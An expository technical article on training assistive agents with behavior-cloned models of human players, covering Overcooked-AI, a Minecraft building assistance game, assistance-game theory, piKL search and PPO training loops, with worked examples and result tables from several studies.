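# Behavior-cloned human models as training partners for assistive agents

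## What a cloned human partner is and why agents train with one

A behavior-cloned human model is a program that imitates how people act in a task. Researchers record people doing the task and fit a model that predicts a person's next action from the current situation. An artificial agent that is learning to help people can then train with this model, or *clone* for short, instead of a person. The agent might be learning to cook alongside people in a video game, build a house they have in mind or answer them in conversation.

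Assistive agents train with a stand-in for the human because reinforcement learning takes millions of steps, in which the agent tries actions, collects a numerical reward and shifts its behavior toward whatever earned more. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a building assistant in a simplified version of Minecraft, the block-building video game, for about 8.2 million steps. That is more than 5,400 building sessions at the full length of 1,500 steps, and they had recorded only 18 sessions with real people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a cooking game, Overcooked-AI. They had about 18,000 recorded steps of human play for each kitchen, while training took several million. Volunteers cannot supply that much play, especially since each new version of the agent needs a partner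 for its training from the start.

Developers of conversational assistants face the same shortage. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a language model on real conversations to write the human's side, then froze this user simulator and let an assistant learn by talking to it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) similarly proposes training mostly with simulated users and using experiments with people to correct those simulated users.

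### Policies, returns and best responses

A *policy* is an agent's rule of action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Laidlaw and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a correct block ten steps from now is worth about 0.6 times as much as one now.

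When a human and an agent act together, their two policies jointly determine the return they can expect, $J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$, with $H$ for the human and $R$ for the robot or assistant. The *best response* to a fixed human policy is the agent policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\pi_R^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_R} J(\pi_H, \pi_R).$$

If a cook always brings onions to the pot and never touches a plate, the best response is to handle the plates. In *self-play*, by contrast, the agent trains with copies of itself, so both arguments of $J$ are the same policy, which changes as the agent improves.

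*Behavior cloning* needs no reward at all. It is ordinary supervised learning: given $N$ recorded pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that a person took in it, the fitting procedure adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the person did. Overcooked-AI has six possible actions, so a model that gives them all equal probability has a loss of $\log 6$, about 1.79, at each step, while one that gives the person's action a probability of 90 percent has a loss of about 0.11. The sum doesn't include situations that the recorded people never got into.

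To train an agent with a clone, the developer fixes $\pi_H$ to the clone and uses reinforcement learning to look for a best response. Strouse, McKee and colleagues call this "behavioral cloning play" in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Carroll and colleagues note that an imitator can seldom do better than the people it copies, but the agent trained this way is not an imitator and can take up whatever role raises the team's score. Training raises $J(\pi_{\text{clone}}, \pi_R)$, but the goal is to raise $J(\pi_{\text{person}}, \pi_R)$.

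### Why self-play serves against opponents and fails with teammates

Training without human data would be simpler. Self-play has produced superhuman chess and Go agents that had no model of people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge to a minimax equilibrium. An agent that follows it in a balanced game will not lose on average, whatever its opponent does, so it doesn't need to have trained with humans.

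Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show how this protection disappears in cooperation. In both, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses. In the competitive tree, the human wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent goes right, expecting 3 against a competent opponent, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, both players want the same high payoff. The agent goes left, expecting the human to help it reach 8, but the human makes a mistake and the payoff is 1, the lowest in the tree.

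Against an opponent, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of $\min_h u(a,h)$, where $h$ is the human's reply and $u$ is the payoff. That value, the 3 above, is a guaranteed minimum, because any other reply leaves the agent at least as well off. With a teammate it assumes is perfect, the agent picks the action with the highest value of $\max_h u(a,h)$. It gets that value, the 8 above, only if the human makes the best reply, and gets less otherwise.

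The same thing happens in a kitchen example from Carroll and colleagues. The human stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a second pot that still needs an onion. The floor plan makes it most efficient for the human to turn around and fetch the onion while the agent delivers the soup. But an observer would guess that the human is about to pick up a plate. An agent that assumes an optimal partner goes for a plate too, and the pot stays unfilled.

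Human error is half of the problem. The other half is that cooperation depends on conventions, and many different conventions may work equally well. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Agents that learn from scratch to exchange messages would almost certainly not arrive at English, so a fluent English speaker could not cooperate with them. More computing power does not help, since nothing in the game favors the human convention. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. This worked very well between the agents, but a human partner would not have understood it, even while playing without error.

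Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players both ally and compete, comes close to a controlled comparison. Bakhtin and colleagues report that DORA, an earlier agent trained by self-play without human data, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game but played poorly in the full game with anyone but copies of itself.

Apparent counterexamples come from the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, where teams of humans and agents have done well even though the agents learned by methods much like self-play. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these teams succeeded because of the agents' individual skill rather than coordination. That seems plausible, since a strong enough player can win with a teammate it doesn't understand, but it is a conjecture. It is also unclear how much of self-play's weakness comes from training without humans and how much from too little variety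 among training partners. Strouse and colleagues describe self-play agents as overfitting to their training partners, and a wider range of artificial partners might in principle fix that.

### The two games

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of the commercial game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move about a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact" with the tile in front, for instance to set an onion on a counter. Carroll and colleagues score a team over 400 steps, so ten soups make 200 points. They designed most of their five layouts to make coordination hard in a particular way:

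- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a different strength, one being better placed for onions and the other for deliveries. The failed delivery described above takes place here.
- *Coordination Ring* requires the cooks to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- *Forced Coordination* removes collisions but leaves neither cook able to serve a soup alone.
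- *Counter Circuit* rewards passing onions across a counter over carrying them around it, a strategy that is not obvious at first.

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft Building Assistance Game puts two players, a human and an assistant, in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. Players can move, place blocks and break blocks. Only the human sees the goal house, so the assistant has to infer what to build from the human's actions. The goals are based on houses that participants in an earlier project built freely, some of which were shrunk to fit. They measure at most 9 by 8 by 8 blocks. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of this kind.

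Both players receive the same reward, which is the drop in the number of place and break actions still needed to turn the current grid into the goal. A correct action therefore earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. The assistant can give some kinds of help while knowing very little about the house. For example, it can dig out a foundation once the human has traced the outline, but to place the final decorations it needs details that only the human can see.

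### The assistance game

The building game is an instance of an *assistance game*, a two-player game with a shared reward that depends on a goal only the human can see. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition under the name in their title. The game consists of

$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

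$S$ is the set of possible situations, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the assistant. $T$ gives the probability of each next situation once both have acted. $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals. At the start, chance draws a first situation and a goal $\theta$ from the distribution $P_0$, and only the human observes $\theta$. The reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ goes to both players, and their joint return is

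$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_{\max}} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right],$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the last step of the episode. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the human's policy depends on the current situation and the goal. The assistant's policy depends on everything that both players have done so far, because that history is its only evidence about $\theta$.

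Under these rules, a person may benefit from acting inefficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot making office supplies. The person can make two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that initially treated all preferences as equally likely would infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the person values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 and gains about 4.

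Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for the best pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant. When an assistant trains with a clone, the human's policy comes from recordings, and the algorithm adjusts only the assistant's. Whether the clone's behavior includes any teaching depends on the recordings, and people who worked alone had nobody to teach.

An Overcooked-AI teammate has an easier job than a building assistant. It is given the recipe and the scoring, so $\Theta$ in effect has a single member, and the agent needs to predict only *how* its partner will go about the task. The building assistant must also infer *what* the task is. But a partner's goal can be uncertain in Overcooked-AI too. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds kitchens with tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves but a person who dislikes onions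 may cook it anyway. An agent trained only with partners who cooked onions spoiled such a person's soup, because its training had never required it to infer what its partner wanted.

Assistance games require an accurate human model because the assistant infers the goal from the person's actions, and the model determines what each action implies about that goal. The model also plays the partner during training, so an assistant trained with an inaccurate model learns to complement behavior that real people don't show.

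*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works through a case where the first of these fails. Two blocks are stacked, and the person wants one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and places a block at the side. A robot that models the person as an expert working alone gives that move a probability of 1 under A and 1/2 under B. If the robot's initial belief in A was 1/4, Bayes' rule raises it only to 2/5, so the robot puts a block on top and completes B. The robot would also have completed B if the person had placed a block on top. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below 1/3, the person has no way to get the right shape.

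A robot with a different model could assume that people choose their moves partly for what those moves convey. Someone who wanted B would have signaled it by building upward, so a block at the side indicates that the person wants A. The robot now builds the right shape from the same action and initial belief as before.

It is less clear how accurate the model has to be. The simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) involve a human who is still learning which of several options gives the most reward. A robot with the wrong model of that learning could fail to help, but it generally did better than a robot that assumed the human had nothing left to learn, which was worse than no robot in almost every case. This suggests that a roughly correct model of the person can help a lot. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan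 prove that a small bias in human behavior, if it falls in the worst possible place, can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

The reassuring half of that result applies to inference from behavior. Reinforcement learning adds another risk, because an agent that searches for higher return over millions of steps will tend to find whichever of its partner's errors raise that return. Carroll and colleagues already warned that reinforcement learning would exploit a clone in situations unlike those in the recordings it was trained on.

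## Recording human play and building the human model

The errors that an agent can exploit are already in a clone before any agent trains with it. Some come from which people researchers record and which games they discard, and others come from what the clone receives as input. Carroll and colleagues, working with Overcooked-AI, and Laidlaw and colleagues, working with Minecraft, both had very little data and used different methods to get more out of it.

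### Overcooked-AI: 64 features and a small network

Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had them cook in pairs on a web page. A full game ran for about 1,200 steps, three times as long as the episodes they later used to score agents. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. The cut-off ranged from 150 points in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. In Forced Coordination a lone player cannot serve any soup, so the cut-off of 160 there must have been based on some other estimate. After these exclusions, 12 paired games remained for Forced Coordination and 15 to 17 for each other layout.

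With so few games, one bad game makes a clone much worse. Carroll and colleagues randomly split each layout's games into two groups and fitted a clone to each, one for training agents and a held-out one for testing them. In Forced Coordination, each clone gets about six games, or twelve players' records, so a player who merely wandered about would supply a twelfth of the examples. Removing weak games avoids this, but it also removes the slow and confused beginners, who may need a capable teammate more than anyone.

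The clone's input is a list of 64 features that Carroll and colleagues designed by hand, rather than the kitchen grid. Most of them give the relative positions of the partner, the nearest onion, dish and soup, and the nearest pot in each of five states, from empty to ready. Others give the player's own position, the direction the player is facing and whether there is an empty counter alongside. A finished soup two tiles ahead is therefore encoded in much the same way anywhere in the kitchen, and the network does not have to learn this from a small number of games. However, the features leave out some detail. For example, they don't include the second-nearest onion, so the clone cannot learn when people prefer that one.

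Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, trained a clone without hand-made features. It received the full state of the game as 26 layers of a 7-by-5 grid (910 numbers), and it never delivered a soup in any of their test kitchens. The missing features explain only part of the failure, because they also used one clone for many different kitchens.

The choice of features might still matter with more recordings. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, cloned a script that moves a robot arm in a human-like way and can produce unlimited demonstrations. When they rescaled some of the inputs, which leaves the information in them unchanged, the clones' losses were almost identical, but their success at the tasks differed widely.

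The Overcooked-AI network has two hidden layers of 64 units and fewer than 9,000 adjustable weights, so it has little capacity to memorize particular games. It also has no memory of the game in progress, so the same input always gives the same action probabilities. Carroll and colleagues observed that real people learned during an episode which way an agent would leave the pot and stepped aside in time, but their clone cannot adapt this way. It also cannot consistently imitate one player, because it blends all the recorded players and its input doesn't indicate which one it is imitating. It may start around the kitchen as one player would, then turn back as another would.

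Some clones got stuck, for instance when two of them kept walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. As far as they could tell, the rule had no important side effects. But it also applies when standing still is sensible, such as when a player is waiting beside a pot for the last few steps of cooking. People wait often when they play. In a later set of Overcooked-AI recordings, Yang and colleagues found that 40 to 65 percent of actions were "wait", probably because the game's clock runs too fast for people to do something useful at every step.

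When Carroll and colleagues paired their clones with copies of themselves, most scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, possibly because good play there requires passing things over a counter, which fails unless both players do their part. Carroll and colleagues also tried a more elaborate imitation method, in which a second network learns to tell the imitator's play from human play, but behavior cloning did better in preliminary tests.

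*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the 2019 recordings, which contain fewer than a hundred games, and clones with two layers of 64 units. It fits the training clone to 70 percent of the games and the held-out clone to the other 30 percent.

### Minecraft: 18 sessions and a network with memory

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In nine of the 18 sessions, the person built alone. In the other nine, the same experienced player helped each time. The builders saw the goal house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game and were told to work quickly and efficiently. The helper could not see the blueprint, and the two could communicate only by watching each other build.

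The sessions with a helper record how a person reacts when someone else places a block correctly or incorrectly, which solo play cannot show. However, they cover reactions to only one helper's style. The blueprint also limits the data, because builders who can always see the finished house have no occasion to forget the plan or change their minds about it.

Imitation is harder here than in Overcooked-AI, because a player has more than 20,000 possible actions instead of six, although most of them are invalid at any given moment. Laidlaw and colleagues used a much larger network, which looks at every cell of the grid and receives the block there now, the block that belongs there and the player who last changed it. Four further choices kept it from simply memorizing 18 sessions or helped it to predict:

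- *Recurrent layers* carry information from one step to the next, which gives the clone a memory of the session.
- *The previous action* is part of the input.
- *Dropout* switches off a random 70 percent of the signals inside the network at each training step, so that no prediction can rest on just a few of them.
- *Permuted block types* swap the materials at random in every example. A stone wall with a stone blueprint might become a wooden wall with a wooden blueprint, and the recorded action changes to match.

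The permutation trains the clone to place whatever material the blueprint shows, whether or not it appeared in the recordings. It also removes any habit tied to a material, such as leaving the glass until last.

Laidlaw and colleagues then removed each choice in turn. The loss in the table is the cross-entropy on human actions, so lower is better. The last two columns give the share of the house that the clone built by itself.

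| Clone | Loss, person alone | Loss, person with helper | Built after 10 min | Built after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| No recurrent layers | 2.13 | 2.12 | 43% | 70% |
| No previous action | 2.40 | 2.36 | 44% | 71% |
| No permuted block types | 2.41 | 2.36 | 35% | 62% |
| No dropout | 2.56 | 2.44 | 30% | 49% |

Dropout and permutation improved both prediction and building. The recurrent layers and the previous action improved only prediction. Without either of them, the clone built at least as fast in the first ten minutes and had built practically as much after 20 minutes.

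Park and Levine found a stronger version of this with their robot arm: giving the clone a history of past situations lowered its loss but made it worse at the tasks. One explanation is that such a clone learns to repeat what it has just done. A person who is walking or laying a row of blocks usually carries on, so predicting the same action again works well, but it doesn't help the clone decide when to stop.

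Memory is still useful in a human model. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a recurrent clone can represent a mixture of people, because the early steps of a session reveal something about the builder's skill, which the clone can use in its later predictions. The Overcooked-AI clone has no memory, so it can only average its players' behavior.

### How small errors compound

Behavior cloning fits each step separately, but the clone then has to act for hundreds of steps in a row. If it takes a badly wrong action once every 100 steps on average, it will complete 400 steps without such an error less than 2 percent of the time.

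The clone makes mistakes that people seldom make, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. A mistake puts the clone in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another, which takes it even further from anything a person did. The difference between the situations a model was fitted on and those in which it is used is called *distribution shift*. The resulting accumulation of mistakes is called *compounding errors*, and the damage can grow faster than the length of the episode.

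Laidlaw and colleagues say compounding errors are the likely reason their clones build slowly. After 20 minutes, the best clone had built 71 percent of the house, and people had built 95 percent. Compounding errors are probably not the only cause, because the clone was already far behind after three minutes, when errors had had much less time to accumulate. By then it had built 9 percent, and people had built 25 percent. Another likely cause is that the clone draws each action at random from its predicted probabilities. When those probabilities are spread over many actions, some of the draws will be wasted moves.

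A clone can outperform the people it copies. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) cloned players of the card game Hanabi from about 235,000 online games with an average score of 15.88 out of 25. The clone averaged 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself. It played the most probable move instead of drawing one at random, which filters out blunders that individual players make only occasionally.

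*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of chess models cloned from players at different ratings. The weakest Maia models seem to outplay the people they copy. The strongest is clearly weaker than its players, except in very fast games, where those players have little time to think ahead. This suggests that clones of good players lack planning.

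### piKL: a clone that plans

Jacob and colleagues add the planning with a tree search that starts from the clone's predictions. They coined the name piKL for a related method in Diplomacy, and later work uses it for the tree search as well. To choose one action, the search runs many short simulations from the current situation, in four steps:

1. In each simulated situation $s$, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

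$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average return from the action in earlier simulations, $\tau$ is the probability the clone assigns to the action, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it.

2. The simulation continues in this way until it reaches a situation that is new to the search.
3. The search updates $Q$ and $N$ for every action along the path.
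4. When the simulations are finished, the model chooses among the actions available now in proportion to how often the search tried each one.

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives the clone relative to the reward. Suppose the search has tried two actions eight times each. The clone gives "keep walking" a probability of 0.8 and "place a block" 0.2, but the estimated value from the simulations is one point higher for placing the block. With $c = 1$, walking scores 0.36 and placing the block scores 1.09, so the next simulation places the block. With $c = 10$, the scores are 3.56 and 1.89, so the next simulation keeps walking, the action the clone gives the higher probability.

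*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a reason to expect human-like results from this procedure. The share of tries that each action receives comes close to the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi).$$

The second term penalizes departures from the clone. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. $\lambda$ rises with $c$, so a very large $c$ reproduces the clone, while a $c$ near zero gives a player that maximizes only the reward.

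In chess and Go, moderate search made the clones stronger and also better at predicting people. The Maia model for players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2 percent of their moves without search and 54.3 percent with it. For professional Go games, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. These gains are small, but with some of the settings that improved prediction, the clone with search also won more than 90 percent of games against the plain clone. Putting too much weight on the reward made prediction worse than it was without search.

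### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared piKL with plain clones and with models trained without human data. Two of their eight models learned to build houses from the reward alone. One used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes the model act like a person who usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes. The other used AlphaZero, which combines tree search with self-improvement and is known for playing chess and Go. Three more models were clones, one fitted to the solo sessions, one to the sessions with a helper and one to all 18 sessions. The last three models each added piKL to one of those clones.

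The two loss columns measure how well each model predicted people who built alone and people who built with the helper. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the clones and piKL models only on sessions they had left out of the fitting. The other columns give the share of a house that the model or a person had completed after building alone for a given time.

| Human model | Loss, alone | Loss, with helper | 3 min | 10 min | 20 min |
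|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, helper sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, helper sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
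| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

A loss of 1.89 means the clone typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15 percent, which is respectable with thousands of alternatives. Spreading the probability evenly over 20,000 actions would give a loss of about 9.9. The PPO model's loss was even higher because it gave high probability to efficient building actions, and people often did something else. Both reward-only models also built about three times as much as people in the first three minutes, so an assistant that trained with either would have a partner that hardly needs help.

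The clone trained on helper sessions built more than the clone trained on solo sessions, 71 percent versus 58, even though both were tested building alone. Perhaps the helper's mistakes gave people more to correct, and the clone learned some of those corrections. But Laidlaw and colleagues also trained the helper-session clone for longer, 80 passes through the data instead of 30, so the reason is uncertain.

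Adding piKL closed most of the gap in building speed but made prediction slightly worse. How much worse depended on $c$, which Laidlaw and colleagues tuned using the clone of all 18 sessions. At $c = 10$ the model built too fast, finishing 39 percent of the house in three minutes, and its loss on people building alone rose to 2.28. At $c = 50$ the loss was 1.91, almost as low as the plain clone's, but the model had built only 65 percent of the house after ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for people. They chose $c = 30$ because it kept the loss low and matched human speed. Because they chose $c$ partly to match human speed, the match is weak evidence that people plan the way piKL does.

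Search had improved prediction in chess and Go but not in Minecraft. One difference that may explain this is that piKL's search in Minecraft simulates a partner who does nothing. For all three clones, search raised the loss more when the person was building with a helper (by 0.21 to 0.23), where that assumption is false, than when the person was building alone (by 0.07 to 0.12), where it is accurate. The piKL builder still responds to blocks that an assistant has already placed, because they are part of the current grid, but it never plans to leave the roof for the assistant to finish, as a real person who has come to trust a helper might well do.

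Plain piKL assigns zero probability to any action its search did not try, so a single such action by a human would make the cross-entropy infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this by using the probabilities that the search would approach with unlimited simulations, which are never zero.

### Which human models produced good assistants

The more important test of a human model is how well an assistant trained with it performs. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight models, then paired every assistant with every model for 100 episodes each. They measured how much of the house the pair completed and how many blocks the simulated human had to place or break.

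The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall on both measures, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used the piKL model of all 18 sessions for the rest of their work, even though the plain clone of the same sessions predicted people better. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) examines the same mismatch in highway driving and in handing objects to a robot.

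This comparison has a built-in bias because six of the eight test partners derive from the same 18 sessions. Three of those six are piKL models that share the assumption of an idle partner, so an assistant trained with one has an advantage with the other two. The result still establishes fairly well that reward-only models make poor training partners, since assistants trained with them failed to generalize to partners that behave more like people.

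### Starting from good play instead of from nothing

piKL needs to run a search every time the human model acts. Yang and colleagues proposed a way to get competence into the clone itself, which they call the Optimal Behavior Prior. Ordinary cloning starts from random weights, so before it has processed any data the network acts more or less at random. In effect, the developer begins by assuming that people do too. Yang and colleagues begin with an agent that already plays well.

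The researchers first trained an agent by self-play in about 1.5 million randomly generated Overcooked-AI kitchens. They then copied its weights into the clone and continued with ordinary behavior cloning. Because the network had already learned the basics of the game, such as what a pot is for, it needed the scarce human data only to learn how people differ from efficient players. In a second version, they froze every layer except the last, so the human data could change only how the network maps its internal features to actions.

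All the "human" data in these experiments came from a simulated person, a small planning program whose rate of waiting Yang and colleagues had matched to real recordings. The examples came from two simulated people playing together in 40 kitchens. The plain clone, which started from random weights, had the lowest loss on new kitchens at 1.60, compared with 1.70 for the clone that started from good play and 1.61 for the partly frozen version. But the plain clone earned nothing in any of the five test kitchens, while the other two delivered soups and came much closer to the simulated person's score.

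The simulated person stands still about half the time, and the plain clone lowered its loss mainly by giving "wait" too much probability. A model that always gave "wait" a probability of one half and split the rest evenly among the other five actions, regardless of what was happening in the kitchen, would have a loss of about 1.5 on such a player, so a clone can reach 1.6 without learning anything about cooking.

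Yang and colleagues then trained agents with each clone and tested them with the simulated person. Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all of the test kitchens, sometimes by slim margins. Agents trained with the plain clone did worse than the self-play agent, which had used no human data. All of the clone-trained agents had started from the self-play agent's weights, so training with the plain clone made them worse partners than they had been.

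This seems to contradict Carroll and colleagues, whose agents did better after training with a clone than after self-play. However, their clone used hand-made features, had only one kitchen to learn, and could cook. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers of Overcooked-AI agents who lack a good enough human model are better off assuming that people play optimally.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks because of how the person was simulated. In the main experiments, the program always chose the next task that required the least effort and made no mistakes carrying it out. It played like an expert who paused, so a clone that starts from expert play has little left to learn about it. Yang and colleagues report similar preliminary results with two versions that also made mistakes, but they tested none of this with real people.

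### The choices a builder faces

The first decision is whom to record, because no later step can restore people missing from the data. Hu and colleagues kept every Hanabi game that a website hosted over a certain period, including lost games. They still think they got few experts, because experts tend to play on other sites. Maia, by contrast, is a set of chess clones, each trained on roughly 10 million games from one rating band. That approach isn't possible with 18 sessions. An easier way to get a range of skill is to vary the amount of search. Hu and colleagues ran piKL at four settings on top of one clone, then trained a single network to imitate any of the four on request. Playing with a copy of itself, the network scored from 21.8 points at the setting closest to the clone to 22.7 at the one that gave the reward the most weight. All four settings produce stronger players than the plain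 clone, so the method adds experts but no beginners.

The partner in the recordings matters because people adjust to whomever they play with. Ideally they would play with the finished agent, but it does not exist yet. Carroll and colleagues suggest repeatedly training an agent, recording people playing with it, and refitting the clone to the new data. The new data capture how people respond to the agent's behavior, including odd behavior that no human partner shows. However, each round requires recruiting new volunteers, which the clone was supposed to avoid.

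The amount of data needed depends on what else goes into the model. Hu and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs a large set of games, and they also ran 500 graphics processors for 42 hours to generate the piKL games. In Minecraft, training on all 18 solo sessions instead of nine lowered the clone's loss on solo builders from 2.11 to 1.89, so a few more afternoons of recording would probably have improved it further. More data does not always help, though. With their robot arm, Park and Levine found two tasks in which a larger set of demonstrations from the same source gave slightly worse clones, and they have no firm explanation for this.

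Planning is an option only when a program can simulate the task and score the result, and when people are actually trying to raise that score. Minecraft meets both conditions, since the recorded builders could see the blueprint that determines the reward. A conversation may not meet either one. There, developers usually prompt an existing language model to play the user, and only sometimes also fine-tune it on real messages.

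Search also removes actions that lower reward, whether they come from poor imitation or from the people being imitated. Developers who want an assistant to notice and repair human mistakes should therefore keep $c$ high enough that the simulated human still makes them, even if the houses take longer to build.

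## Training a teammate against the clone in Overcooked

Once the clone's policy is fixed, only one of the two players is still learning. Carroll and colleagues built the clone into the simulator, so its moves became part of how the kitchen changes from one step to the next. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the best response to the clone.

### The clone as part of the kitchen

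In the two-player game, the next situation $s'$ depends on the agent's action $a$ and the partner's action $b$, through the probability $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$. The agent doesn't know $b$ in advance. It does face a partner that picks $b$ with fixed probabilities, so the agent's own transition probability and reward are averages over the clone's possible actions:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{clone}}(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b),$$

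$$r(s,a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{clone}}(b \mid s)\,R(s,a,b).$$

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write out both averages for a more general case, in which the partner's style can change between episodes.

Suppose the agent and the clone stand on either side of an empty tile, and the agent steps toward it. If the clone steps there too, they collide and neither moves. If the clone does this with a probability of 0.3, the agent's step succeeds with a probability of 0.7, much as it might on a slippery floor. The program samples one action for the clone at each step instead of summing over all its possible actions. Over millions of steps, each outcome occurs about as often as its probability implies.

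The reduction works only if the clone stays the same throughout training and chooses its action from the current situation alone. Carroll and colleagues' clone meets both conditions with one small exception. When the clone gets stuck, a rule frees it with a random action, and that rule depends on how long the clone has been standing still, which the current situation does not show. Real people meet neither condition because they learn as they play.

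An error in the clone becomes an error in the agent's training environment. A reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues compared training with the wrong type of partner to training with the wrong transition probabilities. If real people step onto the contested tile 80 percent of the time and the clone does so at a different rate, the agent has learned to move around the kitchen using the wrong probabilities.

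The agent can also influence the clone, because the clone's input includes the agent's position and the objects it moves. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) points out that a fully shared reward encourages an agent to elicit whatever its training partner does well. For example, the agent might learn to hold back an onion until its partner is on a particular tile and facing a particular way.

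### The training loop

Carroll and colleagues used PPO, the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues later applied to Minecraft. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Thirty simulated kitchens run in parallel. At each step the agent receives the whole kitchen as 20 grids, one for each kind of information, while the clone receives its 64 features. Each draws an action, and the simulator returns the next situation and the reward.
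2. After 12,000 steps, enough for one full 400-step game in every kitchen, the program pauses to update the agent. For each action the agent took, it estimates an *advantage* $A$, which is how much more reward followed than the agent's own forecast for that situation.
3. PPO adjusts the agent's weights to raise the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

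4. The program discards the recorded steps and plays new ones with the updated agent. The clone's weights never change.

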